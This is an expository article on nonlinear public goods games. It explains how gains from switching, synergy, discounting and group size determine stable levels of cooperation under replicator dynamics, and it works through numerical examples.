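# Nonlinear Public Goods Games: How Thresholds and Risk Change the Stability of Cooperation

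## The public goods game and how strategies spread in a population

A public goods game models cooperation in groups. Each member chooses whether to contribute to something that all members then enjoy, including those who contributed nothing. Economists run the game in laboratories with real money, and biologists use it to study organisms that give up something to help one another. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) lists examples ranging from yeast cells that break down sugar outside their own walls to cooperative hunting, fisheries and climate change.

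In the standard, linear game, each contribution adds the same amount to the shared good, however many people have already contributed. In a nonlinear game, that amount changes with the number of contributors, or stays at zero until enough people contribute. The linear game is the natural starting point because its outcome is easy to derive, and the derivation shows which assumption produces it.

### The linear game

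In a group of N members, each cooperator pays c into a common pool and each defector pays nothing. The pool grows by a factor of F, and the group splits it equally among all N members. If k members cooperate, everyone receives kFc/N. A defector keeps all of it, while a cooperator's net payoff is kFc/N − c.

In a group of five with F = 3 and c = 1, each unit in the pool becomes three, so it returns 0.6 to every member.

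| Cooperators in the group | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 2 | – |

In a group of five cooperators, each earns 2, and in a group of five defectors, each earns nothing, yet defectors earn more than cooperators in every mixed group. *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations* (Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues, 2013) defines games with both features as social dilemmas. In each mixed row, defectors earn exactly 1 more, which is the cost c, because everyone receives the same share but only cooperators contribute.

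That lead is not what a player gives up by contributing. Suppose two of the five cooperate, and one of the three defectors, now earning 1.2, considers joining them. The group would then have three cooperators, and the newcomer would earn 0.8. The loss is 0.4 and not 1, since 0.6 of the player's own unit comes back. In general, a player with j cooperating co-players gains

(j + 1)Fc/N − c − jFc/N = c(F/N − 1)

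by cooperating instead of defecting. This quantity is the gain from switching. The number j cancels out, so in the linear game the gain is the same whatever the others do.

The two comparisons can have opposite signs. If F rises to 6 in the same group of five, each unit contributed returns 1.2 to every member, including the contributor. With two cooperators present, a defector earns 2.4. By switching, that player would earn 2.6, which is 0.2 more than before but 1 less than the 3.6 each of the two remaining defectors would earn. Hauert and McAvoy call refusing to contribute in such a game an act of spite, because the player accepts a smaller payoff and everyone else loses more.

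Defectors' payoff advantage over cooperators in the same group is therefore a poor guide to whether cooperation can last. It equals c in any game where contributors pay c and all members benefit equally, whether or not the return is linear. The gain from switching strategies, by contrast, depends on how the good grows with contributions, and in a large population this gain determines which strategy spreads.

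### From payoffs to populations

Classical game theory studies how a rational player works out the best choice, while evolutionary game theory studies which strategies become more common in a population whose members each carry a strategy. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) allows strategies to spread in several ways, including inheritance, learning and copying. In biology, a payoff represents reproductive success, and a strategy spreads because its carriers leave more offspring. In a human society, a strategy can spread because people imitate those who are doing well.

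Let x be the fraction of cooperators in the population, and let fC and fD be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The simplest assumption, which Hofbauer and Sigmund trace to a 1978 paper by Taylor and Jonker, is that the share of a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. That average is x·fC + (1 − x)·fD. Subtract it from fC, multiply by x, and the result is the replicator equation:

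dx/dt = x(1 − x)(fC − fD)

Cooperators increase when they earn more on average than defectors and decrease when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) scales the speed of this change and, under imitation, reflects how often cooperators and defectors meet. Only these meetings can change anyone's behaviour, and they are most frequent when the two types are equally common.

Strategies can spread through reproduction or imitation, and Hauert and McAvoy start from a process for each in a finite population. In the first, individuals reproduce in proportion to their fitness, and each offspring replaces a random member of the population. In the second, a player compares payoffs with another player chosen at random, and the probability of copying that player rises with how much more the other earns. As the population grows very large, both processes approach the replicator equation or a variant that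 runs at a different speed, with the same resting states and stability. The same analysis therefore applies to reproduction and imitation here, though biologists and economists would measure the payoffs very differently.

The averages fC and fD depend on who meets whom. The usual assumption is a well-mixed population: it is infinitely large, and groups form at random. The chance that exactly j of a player's N − 1 co-players cooperate then follows the binomial formula,

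(N − 1 choose j) · x^j · (1 − x)^(N − 1 − j)

where the first term counts the ways to pick which j co-players are the cooperators. If 30% of the population cooperates and groups have five members, a player meets no cooperators with probability 0.24, one with probability 0.41, two with 0.26, three with 0.08, and four in fewer than one group in a hundred.

In such a large population, these probabilities are the same for a cooperator and a defector. The difference fC − fD is therefore the average gain from switching, with each possible value of j weighted by its binomial probability. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) write the replicator equation in this form in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* and base their analysis on it.

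Defectors beat cooperators in every mixed group, yet cooperators can earn more on average across the population. In the earlier case with F = 6, if half the population cooperates, either type has two cooperating co-players on average. A defector's group then contains two cooperators, for a payoff of 2.4, while a cooperator's group contains three, counting the cooperator, for a payoff of 2.6. Cooperators do better overall because they are more often in groups with many cooperators, and a few are in groups with no defectors. Hauert and McAvoy identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses in the pooled data. The reversal requires groups to be small samples of a larger population. If one group contained everybody, all players would draw on the same pool, defectors would be ahead by c, and imitation would spread defection even when each defector could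 gain by contributing.

### Rest points and stability

A rest point is a value of x at which dx/dt is zero. The replicator equation always has rest points at x = 0 (full defection) and x = 1 (full cooperation), because a population with only one strategy has no other to copy or inherit. It may also have interior rest points, wherever fC equals fD. A rest point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance and unstable if the disturbance grows. An interior rest point is stable when cooperators earn more on average just below it and defectors earn more just above it. Full defection is stable if defectors earn more on average when cooperators are rare, and full cooperation is stable if cooperators earn more on average when defectors are rare.

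In the linear game every possible gain equals c(F/N − 1), so their average does too, and

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · c(F/N − 1)

If F is below N, the right-hand side is negative for every x between 0 and 1, so cooperators decline from any mixed starting point and full defection is the only stable outcome. With N = 5, F = 3 and c = 1, the gain is −0.4, and a population that begins with 99% cooperators has 1% left after about 23 units of time. Over that time the average payoff, c(F − 1)x, falls from 1.98 to 0.02, even though the strategy that spreads is always the one that earns more.

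Full cooperation is still a rest point here, but an unstable one. A player who calculated the best reply would defect at once. Imitators keep cooperating until the first defector appears, and then they begin to copy that player.

The outcome depends on whether F is above or below the group size N. At F = N, a contributor gets back exactly what they contributed, and *Evolutionary dynamics in stochastic nonlinear public goods games* (2024) finds neutral drift, in which neither strategy has an advantage and only chance moves the population. Above N, everyone ends up cooperating. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) classes this change as a discontinuous transition, from no cooperators to all cooperators with no mixed state in between. Most work on the linear game assumes that F lies between 1 and N, where the group gains from a contribution but the contributor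 loses. *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion* (2012), for instance, starts from the net cost c(1 − F/N) before adding punishment.

The prediction for this range describes people poorly. Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006) acknowledge in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas* that participants in laboratory games contribute readily. Researchers usually respond by keeping the linear payoffs and adding a mechanism such as repeated encounters, reputation, punishment, or neighbours who interact mainly with one another. The other option is to change the payoffs themselves.

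Biologists often define stability in terms of strategies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), John Maynard Smith introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy in 1972, and his 1973 paper with George Price made it widely known. If everyone uses such a strategy, a small number of newcomers using any other strategy will die out. In two-player games, this means that either the resident strategy earns more against itself than the newcomer earns against it, or both earn the same against the resident and the resident earns more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself.

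In the linear game with F = 3, a lone cooperator among four defectors earns −0.4, while each player in a group of defectors earns 0, so defection is evolutionarily stable. Cooperation is not evolutionarily stable, because a lone defector among four cooperators earns 2.4, while each player in a group of cooperators earns 2. Evolutionary stability only guarantees resistance to a small share of newcomers. Hofbauer and Sigmund define it with an invasion barrier, a share below which the newcomers fail and above which they may succeed.

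Peña and colleagues note that for two-strategy games in a well-mixed population, the stable rest points of the replicator equation correspond to evolutionarily stable strategies. This includes mixtures, so the same mathematics describes a stable population with 40% cooperators and one in which every member cooperates with probability 0.4.

### Four patterns for two players

With only two players, there are two gains from switching, one when the partner defects and one when the partner cooperates. In the standard notation, two cooperators get R each and two defectors get P each. When the players choose differently, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. In a social dilemma, Hauert and colleagues require both R and T to exceed both P and S. This leaves open only whether R is larger than T and whether S is larger than P. These comparisons determine the signs of the two gains, so four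 patterns are possible.

- In the prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S) both gains are negative. Sigmund (2011), in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory*, has two people decide whether to give the other 15 dollars at a cost of 5 to themselves. Giving loses 5 whatever the other does, so neither gives, although both would have been 10 better off.
- The snowdrift game (T > R > S > P) takes its name from two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. If the other driver shovels, it pays to stay in the car. If the other driver stays put, it is better to shovel than to wait for spring.
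- In the stag hunt (R > T > P > S) the best choice is to match the partner.
- By-product mutualism (R > T > S > P) makes contributing the better choice in both cases, and the dilemma disappears.

An invented example can produce all four. Contributing always costs 2, and only the benefits each player receives from one contributor and from two contributors vary.

| Pattern | Benefit from one contributor | Benefit from two | Gain if partner defects | Gain if partner cooperates | Outcome in a population |
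|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | All defect |
| Snowdrift | 3 | 4 | +1 | −1 | Half cooperate, half defect |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 5 | −1 | +2 | All cooperate if x starts above 1/3, otherwise all defect |
| By-product mutualism | 3 | 6 | +1 | +1 | All cooperate |

Setting the average gain to zero gives the mixed outcomes. For the snowdrift row, the gain is (1 − x) − x, which is positive below x = 1/2 and negative above it, so the population settles at x = 1/2, a coexistence point. For the stag hunt row, the gain is −(1 − x) + 2x, which is negative below x = 1/3 and positive above it, so x = 1/3 is a coordination barrier between two stable outcomes. This is called bistability. Apart from the neutral case, in which every mixture is at rest, a two-player game with two strategies has no other kinds of outcome.

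It can be hard to tell which pattern a real interaction follows. Sticklebacks prefer to approach a predator in pairs, and biologists long treated this as a prisoner's dilemma. According to Hauert and colleagues, experiments by 2006 had established only that T > R > S. It was still unknown whether P is greater than S, which would make the interaction a prisoner's dilemma, or less than S, which would make it a snowdrift game. The pattern can also change over time. Among viruses that infect bacteria, researchers found a prisoner's dilemma between cooperative and defecting strains inside the host cell, but selection then changed the payoffs until the two strains coexisted as in a snowdrift game.

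In the prisoner's dilemma and by-product mutualism rows of the table, the second contributor adds as much as the first, so both games are linear. In a group of two, they have F = 1.5 and F = 3, which fall on either side of the boundary at F = N. A linear game cannot produce the snowdrift or stag hunt rows. The coexistence in snowdrift requires the second contribution to be worth less than the first, and the coordination barrier in the stag hunt requires it to be worth more.

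The linear game assumes a constant return per contributor. Hauert and McAvoy think linear public goods are probably the exception in nature, and they quote a remark by Archetti and Scheuring that none had been reported outside artificial experiments. This is weak evidence, because so few researchers have measured the returns. But there are also physical reasons to expect nonlinear returns. A well-fed cell gains little from more food, and some enzymes work disproportionately better at higher concentrations. Once the return varies, a group of N players has N separate gains from switching, one for each possible number of cooperating co-players, and their average can change sign as cooperators become more common.

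## How the gain from switching determines which outcomes are stable

A player's gain from switching is d0 when no co-player cooperates, d1 when one does, and so on up to d(N − 1) when all of them do. This list is the gain sequence. In a public goods game, dj is the extra benefit a player receives when the number of contributors rises from j to j + 1, minus the cost of contributing. In the linear game, all N entries are equal. Peña and colleagues point out that if the benefit and the cost can vary freely with the number of contributors, any list of numbers can be the gain sequence of some public goods game. A general method therefore has to work for any gain sequence.

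In a well-mixed population with a fraction x of cooperators, the average gain under the binomial odds is

g(x) = sum over j from 0 to N − 1 of (N − 1 choose j) · x^j · (1 − x)^(N − 1 − j) · dj

The gain function g(x) = fC − fD is the expected payoff of cooperating minus that of defecting when a fraction x of the population cooperates. The replicator equation is then dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x). Its interior rest points are the zeros of g between 0 and 1, which are stable where g falls through zero as x increases and unstable where g rises through zero.

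The zeros of g are hard to find in large groups. For two players g is a straight line and for three it is a parabola, but in a group of N the highest power of x is N − 1, and no general formula gives the zeros once a group has more than five members. For many years theorists therefore studied one benefit formula at a time, with long algebra or a computer. Peña and colleagues showed that in most of these games the signs of the gains are nearly enough to determine which outcomes are stable.

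### Two rules about signs

Their method relies on g being a Bernstein polynomial, a sum weighted by binomial probabilities. The curve of such a polynomial follows the general shape of its list of coefficients, which here are the gains themselves. It starts at d0 when x = 0 and ends at d(N − 1) when x = 1. In between, it never rises above the largest gain or drops below the smallest, and if the gains increase along the list, g increases too. According to Peña and colleagues, Cuesta and co-workers noticed this connection in 2007 but did not follow it up.

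Near x = 0, g has the same sign as the first non-zero entry in the gain sequence, and near x = 1 it has the same sign as the last non-zero entry. Full defection is therefore stable exactly when the first non-zero gain is negative, and full cooperation is stable exactly when the last non-zero gain is positive. When cooperators are very rare, almost every player has no cooperating co-players, so whether cooperation spreads depends on d0. If d0 is zero, it depends on the few groups that do contain another cooperator. With gains of 0, 2 and −1 in a group of three, g(x) = 4x − 5x², which is positive between x = 0 and x = 0.8, so a few cooperators can invade a population of defectors. Broom, Cannings and Vickers (1997) had already reached these stability conditions in *Multi-player matrix games*.

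The other rule limits the number of interior rest points. Delete any zeros from the gain sequence and count how many times the sign changes from one entry to the next. The number of interior rest points equals that count or is smaller by an even number. (A point where g touches zero without crossing it counts as two.) The rule follows from a theorem of Descartes on ordinary polynomials. Let z = x/(1 − x), the number of cooperators per defector, which runs from zero to infinity as x runs from 0 to 1. Dividing g by (1 − x)^(N − 1), which is positive, gives

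g(x)/(1 − x)^(N − 1) = sum over j of (N − 1 choose j) · dj · z^j

The right-hand side is a polynomial in z whose coefficients have the same signs as the gains, because the binomial factors are all positive. By Descartes' rule of signs, the number of positive zeros equals the number of sign changes in its coefficients or is smaller by an even number. Each positive z corresponds to one x between 0 and 1.

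Gokhale and Traulsen (2010) had already observed part of this in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*. They noted that the direction of selection cannot change more often than the gains change sign. They also noted that a game can have the maximum of N − 1 interior rest points only if every pair of neighbouring gains has opposite signs, though this condition does not guarantee the maximum. The "even number" clause makes the rule precise. For example, if the gains change sign an odd number of times, at least one interior rest point must exist.

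### No sign changes, or one

The two rules settle every case with at most one sign change and most of what matters with two.

| Signs of the gains, in order | Full defection | Full cooperation | Interior rest points |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | Stable | Unstable | None |
| + | Unstable | Stable | None |
| − + | Stable | Stable | One, unstable |
| + − | Unstable | Unstable | One, stable |
| − + − | Stable | Unstable | Two if g rises above zero (lower unstable, upper stable), none if g stays below zero |
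| + − + | Unstable | Stable | Two if g falls below zero (lower stable, upper unstable), none if g stays above zero |

A single sign change gives exactly one interior rest point, since one minus an even number cannot be zero. The top four rows are therefore the four outcomes of two-player games from the previous section: the prisoner's dilemma, by-product mutualism, the stag hunt and the snowdrift game. A group of fifty whose gains change sign once has the same pattern of stable outcomes as a pair, although its interior rest point is usually in a different place.

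Motro (1991), in *Co-operation and defection*, studied a case of this kind, in which a flock feeds on rich clumps of food that are rare and hard to find. Each animal can join the search, which is costly and risky, or leave it to the others and still eat once the flock finds a clump. Motro proved that the population has at most one interior rest point if every searcher bears the same cost and each additional searcher always adds more than the one before, or always adds less. The sign count gives the same result, because the gains from switching then either rise or fall along the whole sequence and so change sign at most once.

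The same approach works for some repeated games. Peña and colleagues consider groups that play the linear game for several rounds. Some members contribute in the first round and continue as long as at least M players contributed in the previous round, while defectors never contribute. If a defector switches to this conditional strategy when fewer than M − 1 co-players use it, contributions stop after the first round, and the switcher loses a little in that round only. If exactly M − 1 co-players use it, the switch keeps them contributing for the rest of the game. If more than M − 1 use it, they would have continued anyway, and the switcher loses in every round. For M between 2 and N − 1 and enough rounds, the gain from switching therefore has the signs − + − as the number of conditional co-players rises. Below a critical number of rounds, defection takes over from any starting point, and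 above it there are two interior rest points.

### Two sign changes

With two sign changes, there may be two interior rest points or none, and the signs don't determine which. Two examples with groups of three show why.

Suppose the gains are −1, 2 and −1. These are the gains if contributing costs 1 and the group obtains a good worth 3 to each member when at least two members contribute. A lone contributor wastes the cost, a second contributor secures the good, and a third adds nothing. Averaging the gains gives

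g(x) = −(1 − x)² + 2 · 2x(1 − x) − x² = −1 + 6x − 6x²

which is zero at x = 0.211 and x = 0.789. The first is the coordination barrier, xL. From any starting point above it, short of full cooperation, the population moves to the coexistence point, xR, at 0.789.

Now let the good be worth 1.5 instead of 3. The gains become −1, 0.5 and −1, with the same signs in the same order, but

g(x) = −1 + 3x − 3x²

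has its maximum at x = 1/2, where it equals −0.25. It is negative everywhere, so defection takes over from every mixed starting point.

The difference comes from how often a player's contribution matters. A player has exactly one cooperating co-player with probability 2x(1 − x), which peaks at one half when x = 1/2. Even at that mix, a player collects the middle gain in half of all groups and loses 1 in the other half, so the middle gain must exceed 1, not just be positive, for cooperating to raise the player's average payoff.

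When the middle gain is exactly 1, g touches zero at x = 1/2 without crossing it. That rest point is unstable. Populations with more cooperators drift down to it, but any disturbance that takes them below one half leads to full defection.

Cooperation disappears abruptly as the middle gain falls. At a middle gain of 1.1, the barrier is at 0.391 and the coexistence point is at 0.609, so a population can still hold 61% cooperators. As the gain falls further, the two points meet at one half and vanish, and at 0.9 there is no interior rest point. *The evolution of n-player cooperation* (Bach, Helvik and Christiansen, 2006) found this behaviour in a three-player game with a threshold, and calls the change a catastrophic event that ends the region where cooperators and defectors can coexist.

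The maximum of g distinguishes the cases. It is easy to find if the gains first rise and then fall, as they do when every contribution costs the same and each adds more than the last at first, but less later. The slope of g is N − 1 times another Bernstein polynomial, whose coefficients are the differences between neighbouring gains. For the gains −1, 2 and −1, the differences are 3 and −3, and the slope is 6 − 12x. The differences change sign once, so g has exactly one peak, here at x = 1/2. For larger groups, a computer can find the peak quickly.

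Raising a constant cost lowers the whole gain curve by the same amount. With the good worth 3, g(x) = 6x(1 − x) − c, which peaks at 1.5 − c, so coexistence is possible for any cost below 1.5 and impossible above it. Bach and colleagues proved that such a critical cost exists for one class of benefit curves, and Peña and colleagues extended the result to every S-shaped curve. In both results, two interior rest points exist only if the cost also exceeds what the first contributor adds and what the last one adds, because otherwise the gains change sign fewer than twice.

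When the signs run + − +, the minimum of g matters instead of the maximum. *Cooperative Dilemmas with Binary Actions and Multiple Players* (Peña and Nöldeke, 2023) gives a three-player example with gains of 1, −1/4 and 1/2. A player with exactly one cooperating co-player would do better to defect, but g(x) = 1 − 2.5x + 2x² never falls below about 0.22. Cooperators therefore earn more on average at every x, and the population moves to full cooperation despite the temptation to defect in some groups.

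### Where the method weakens

With three or more sign changes, the rules still determine whether full defection and full cooperation are stable, and they still limit the number of rest points in between, but it is much harder to tell which of the remaining possibilities occurs. In a group of four with gains of 1, −2, 2 and −1, full defection and full cooperation are both unstable, and g is zero at x = 0.173, 0.5 and 0.827. The outer two points are stable, so the population settles at either 17% or 83% cooperators, depending on where it starts. Gains of 1, −0.5, 0.5 and −1 have the same signs, but the only interior rest point is x = 0.5, and it is stable. One extreme value of g no longer separates the cases, because the curve can have both a dip and a hump between its ends.

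Peña and colleagues argue that this seldom matters in practice, since most multi-player games in the literature have at most two sign changes. That is true of the games theorists have written down, but a gain sequence estimated from data could change sign more often, if only because of measurement error in gains close to zero. With two strategies, a researcher who knows the gains can still plot g and read off the rest points. But beyond two sign changes, there is no general result that holds for every game with a given pattern.

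The limits are more serious when there are more than two strategies, because the state of the population is no longer a single number x and counting signs along one list does not work. Gokhale and Traulsen showed that a game with four players and three strategies can have up to nine isolated rest points at which all the strategies are present, compared with at most one for any two-player game. When they drew every payoff at random from a uniform distribution, few games had many such rest points, but about 24% of the games with four players and three strategies had two or more.

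*Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Multiplayer Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) presents an algorithm for such games that takes each possible subset of strategies, looks for an equilibrium that uses exactly that subset, and tests whether any mutant could invade. The algorithm assumes that each subset has at most one equilibrium, and Ganzfried treats exceptions as vanishingly rare when payoffs are random. But the three-player game with gains of −1, 2 and −1 has two equilibria that mix cooperation and defection, as do all games with slightly different gains. The algorithm never reports an unstable strategy as stable, but in the game with gains of exactly −1, 2 and −1 it could find the barrier at 0.211 and miss the coexistence point at 0.789.

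### Stable outcomes and efficient ones

The signs of the gains determine where a population can settle, but not whether its members would be better off with a different mix of strategies. Peña and Nöldeke compare the stable outcomes with the social optimum, the value of x that maximizes the population's average payoff.

They call an action cooperative if everyone earns more when all choose it than when nobody does, and if one player's switch to it never lowers any co-player's payoff and sometimes raises it. They define a cooperative dilemma as a game with such an action in which at least one evolutionarily stable outcome differs from the social optimum. The linear game with F = 6 in groups of five is a social dilemma by the definition of Zukewich and colleagues, but it is not a cooperative dilemma, because its only stable outcome, full cooperation, is also the social optimum.

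A stable outcome of a cooperative dilemma provably has less cooperation than the social optimum, unless the stable outcome is full cooperation. In that case, full cooperation is the optimum.

When a player switches to cooperation, the group's total payoff changes by that player's gain plus the co-players' gains, but only the player's own gain affects which strategy spreads. At a coexistence point, the player's gain is zero on average while the co-players still benefit, so a slightly larger fraction of cooperators, x, would raise the average payoff. A smaller x would lower it, because neither type would earn more and at least one would earn less. The x that maximizes the average payoff is therefore above the coexistence point. Full defection is never optimal because universal cooperation gives a higher average payoff by definition.

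In the three-player game where the good is worth 3, the average payoff at the coexistence point of 0.789 is 1.87. The average would peak at 2.03 with 94% cooperators. Full cooperation yields slightly less, 2 each, because a third contributor bears the cost and adds nothing. Full defection, the other stable outcome, yields 0. If the good is worth 1.5, the average payoff would peak at 0.56 with 87% cooperators, but the only stable outcome is full defection.

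The result depends on the requirement that a switch to cooperation harms no individual co-player. If the definition required only that the co-players never lose in total, it would include a three-player game given by Peña and Nöldeke. In that game, cooperators earn 0, 1 or 1.1 with zero, one or two cooperating co-players, and defectors earn 1, 2 or 1. The gains from switching to cooperation are −1, −1 and 0.1, so full cooperation is stable and pays 1.1 each. But a population with 35% cooperators would average 1.15, so the stable outcome has too much cooperation. Unusually, a defector's payoff falls from 2 to 1 when the second co-player starts to cooperate. In a public goods game with a fixed cost, and a benefit that never shrinks as contributors join, an extra contributor cannot hurt anyone in this way.

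## Returns that grow or shrink with each extra contributor

The sign rules apply to any gain sequence, but they don't specify which sequences a real good would produce. Hauert and colleagues tied the gains to production with a single extra number, w. The first cooperator in a group creates a benefit b, which all N members share equally. Each additional cooperator adds w times what the previous one added. If w is above 1, each contributor adds more than the one before, which they call synergy. If w is below 1, each adds less, which they call discounting. (Economists use "discounting" for the lower value of future payoffs, but here everything happens in one round.) If w equals 1, the game is the linear one with F = b/c.

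### Synergy and discounting

In a group with k cooperators, a defector receives

(b/N)(1 + w + w² + ... + w^(k − 1))

and a cooperator receives the same minus c. A player with j cooperating co-players who switches to cooperation therefore gains

dj = (b/N)w^j − c

To average this over the binomial odds, consider one co-player at a time. Each co-player who cooperates multiplies the benefit of switching by w, and each one who defects leaves it unchanged. On average a co-player multiplies it by 1 − x + wx, and there are N − 1 of them, so

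g(x) = (b/N)(1 − x + wx)^(N − 1) − c

Setting this to zero gives the only possible interior rest point:

x* = [1 − (cN/b)^(1/(N − 1))]/(1 − w)

The gains either rise or fall along the whole sequence, so the signs of the first and last gains determine which outcomes are stable. Both signs depend on cN/b, the cost of cooperating divided by the first cooperator's own share of the benefit they create. The first gain is positive if cN/b is below 1, and the last is positive if cN/b is below w^(N − 1).

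| Condition | Outcome | Two-player counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| cN/b is above both 1 and w^(N − 1) | All defect | Prisoner's dilemma |
| w^(N − 1) < cN/b < 1 | Cooperators and defectors coexist at x* | Snowdrift |
| 1 < cN/b < w^(N − 1) | All cooperate if x starts above x*, otherwise all defect | Stag hunt |
| cN/b is below both 1 and w^(N − 1) | All cooperate | By-product mutualism |

Coexistence requires discounting, and a coordination barrier requires synergy. The other two outcomes can occur with either.

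Both examples use groups of five with c = 1. In the synergy example, b = 4 and w = 1.2, and in the discounting example, b = 10 and w = 0.8.

| Cooperating co-players | Gain with synergy | Gain with discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.66 | −0.18 |

With synergy, cN/b is 1.25, which lies between 1 and 1.2⁴ = 2.07. The fourth root of 1.25 is 1.0574, so there is a coordination barrier at x* = 0.0574/0.2 = 0.287. A population that starts with 25% cooperators ends with none, while one that starts with 35% ends with only cooperators. At the barrier, a player has only 1.15 cooperating co-players on average, although switching to cooperation raises a player's payoff only with two or more. The much larger gains in occasional groups with three or four cooperators make up for many small losses.

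With discounting, cN/b is 0.5, which lies between 0.8⁴ = 0.41 and 1. The fourth root of 0.5 is 0.841, so the population settles at a cooperator share of x* = 0.159/0.2 = 0.796 from any mixed starting point. A player earns more by defecting only when all four co-players cooperate. At 80% cooperators, that happens in 40% of groups, often enough to cancel the gains from cooperating in the other groups.

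As in other cooperative dilemmas, players earn less at the coexistence point than at the social optimum, averaging 5.00 instead of 5.72. The optimum here is full cooperation, because even the fifth contributor creates a total benefit of 4.1 at a cost of 1. In an online tutorial on the model (2005), Christoph Hauert sees this shortfall as what remains of the dilemma in the coexistence regime.

Cooperation also responds differently to changes in the benefit b under discounting and synergy. In the discounting example with c = 1, cooperators first appear when b passes 5, and their share rises smoothly until it reaches 100% at b = 12.2. In the synergy example, a population of defectors also remains unchanged until b reaches 5, but then it switches entirely to cooperation. If b later falls, cooperation holds until b drops below 5/2.07 = 2.41. For any b between 2.41 and 5, whether everyone cooperates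 or no one does therefore depends on the population's history. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* calls the smooth change a continuous transition and the jump a discontinuous one, and its simulations of 12,000 players match the formulas closely.

### Why group size matters twice

In this model a larger group splits each contribution among more people, which lowers every gain. But a larger group also contains more cooperators at any given x, and that matters separately. Peña and Nöldeke (2018), in *Group size effects in social evolution*, isolate the second effect by assuming that each member enjoys the full benefit however many others share it. The gain functions of neighbouring group sizes then obey

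gN(x) = gN+1(x) − (x/N) · (slope of gN+1 at x)

Larger groups have lower barriers to cooperation, but also a lower level of cooperation where the two types coexist. At a rest point of the larger group, gN+1 is zero. If that point is a barrier, the slope is positive, so gN is negative there and the smaller group has a higher barrier. If it is a coexistence point, the slope is negative, so gN is positive and the smaller group settles at a higher level of cooperation. Intuitively, each player meets more cooperators in a larger group, which makes contributing more worthwhile under synergy and less worthwhile under discounting.

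When members must split the benefit, the dilution lowers coexistence further but counteracts the fall in the barrier. Peña and Nöldeke prove the first effect and show with examples that the barrier can rise or fall. The two examples above show the size of each effect when only N changes.

| Group size | Discounting: cooperators at the stable outcome | Synergy: coordination barrier |
|---|---|---|
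| 4 | 100% | None, all cooperate |
| 5 | 80% | 0.29 |
| 6 | 49% | 0.42 |
| 8 | 16% | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0% | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.17 |

With discounting, adding five members is enough to eliminate cooperation. With synergy, cooperation becomes harder to establish as groups grow to ten members and easier beyond that. Hauert and colleagues concluded that smaller groups favour cooperation in both cases, which is true for the groups they plotted, of up to ten members. They also wrote that synergistic groups above a critical size revert to pure defection. However, their condition for bistability, cN/b < w^(N − 1), implies that large enough groups are bistable, because the right-hand side eventually outgrows the left.

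The low barriers in large groups may be unrealistic. If each cooperator adds 20% more than the one before, the hundredth adds about 70 million times as much as the first. No physical good grows like that for long, so the lower half of the synergy column probably reflects the formula rather than how large groups would behave.

Field evidence is consistent with discounting. Peña and Nöldeke cite many studies in which animals spend less time watching for predators when their group is larger, as one would expect if a few watchers provide most of the protection. This is only a partial test, because each animal in a large group is also less likely to be the one caught, which would reduce vigilance even without free riding.

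### A multiplier that changes with the number of contributors

Hauert and McAvoy start from the linear game and let the multiplication factor itself depend on how many people contribute. A lone contributor's payment grows by a factor of F1, payments in a group of N contributors grow by FN, and the factor moves between the two in equal steps:

F(k) = F1 + (k − 1)(FN − F1)/(N − 1)

In a group of N players with k cooperators, each cooperator contributes c and everyone receives kF(k)c/N. The good has economies of scale if the multiplier F rises with k, and diminishing returns if it falls.

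An extra contributor does two things here. The newcomer's own payment enters the pool, and the change in the factor applies to all the money already there. Working out (j + 1)F(j + 1) − jF(j) gives a gain from switching of

dj = (c/N)[F1 + 2j(FN − F1)/(N − 1)] − c

The gains now change by equal amounts from one entry to the next, whereas in the 2006 model their benefit part changes by equal ratios. They reach zero when the number of cooperating co-players is

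k* = (N − 1)(N − F1)/(2(FN − F1))

With economies of scale, a player does better to cooperate when more than k* co-players do. With diminishing returns, cooperating pays when fewer than k* do. (If k* is negative or larger than N − 1, the same choice is best in every group.)

Because the gain is linear in the number of cooperating co-players, its average depends only on the average of that number, (N − 1)x. Evolution therefore changes direction at the rest point x* = k*/(N − 1), where k* is the number of cooperating co-players at which a calculating player would change sides. This formula does not hold in the 2006 model. In its synergy example, the gain crosses zero at 1.22 cooperators among four co-players, or 31%, while evolution changes direction at 29%.

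In groups of eight with F1 = 3 and FN = 7, k* is 4.375, so cooperating gives the higher payoff once at least five of the seven co-players cooperate, and the barrier is at x* = 0.625. Full cooperation is stable when 2FN − F1 exceeds N, and here that quantity is 11. This holds even though the factor never reaches the group size of 8, because each new contributor also raises the factor applied to everyone else's contributions. In the linear game, a constant factor of 7 leads to full defection.

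Hauert and McAvoy also write F1 = F − a and FN = F + a, so that F is the middle value and a measures the nonlinearity. The bracket in the gain then rises or falls from F − a when no co-player cooperates to F + 3a when all do, and it equals F when a quarter of them cooperate. If F equals N, the case in which a linear game would return each contributor's money exactly, the switching point is k* = (N − 1)/4 for any value of a. A quarter of the co-players is then the minimum number of cooperators that makes cooperating worthwhile under economies of scale, and the maximum under diminishing returns.

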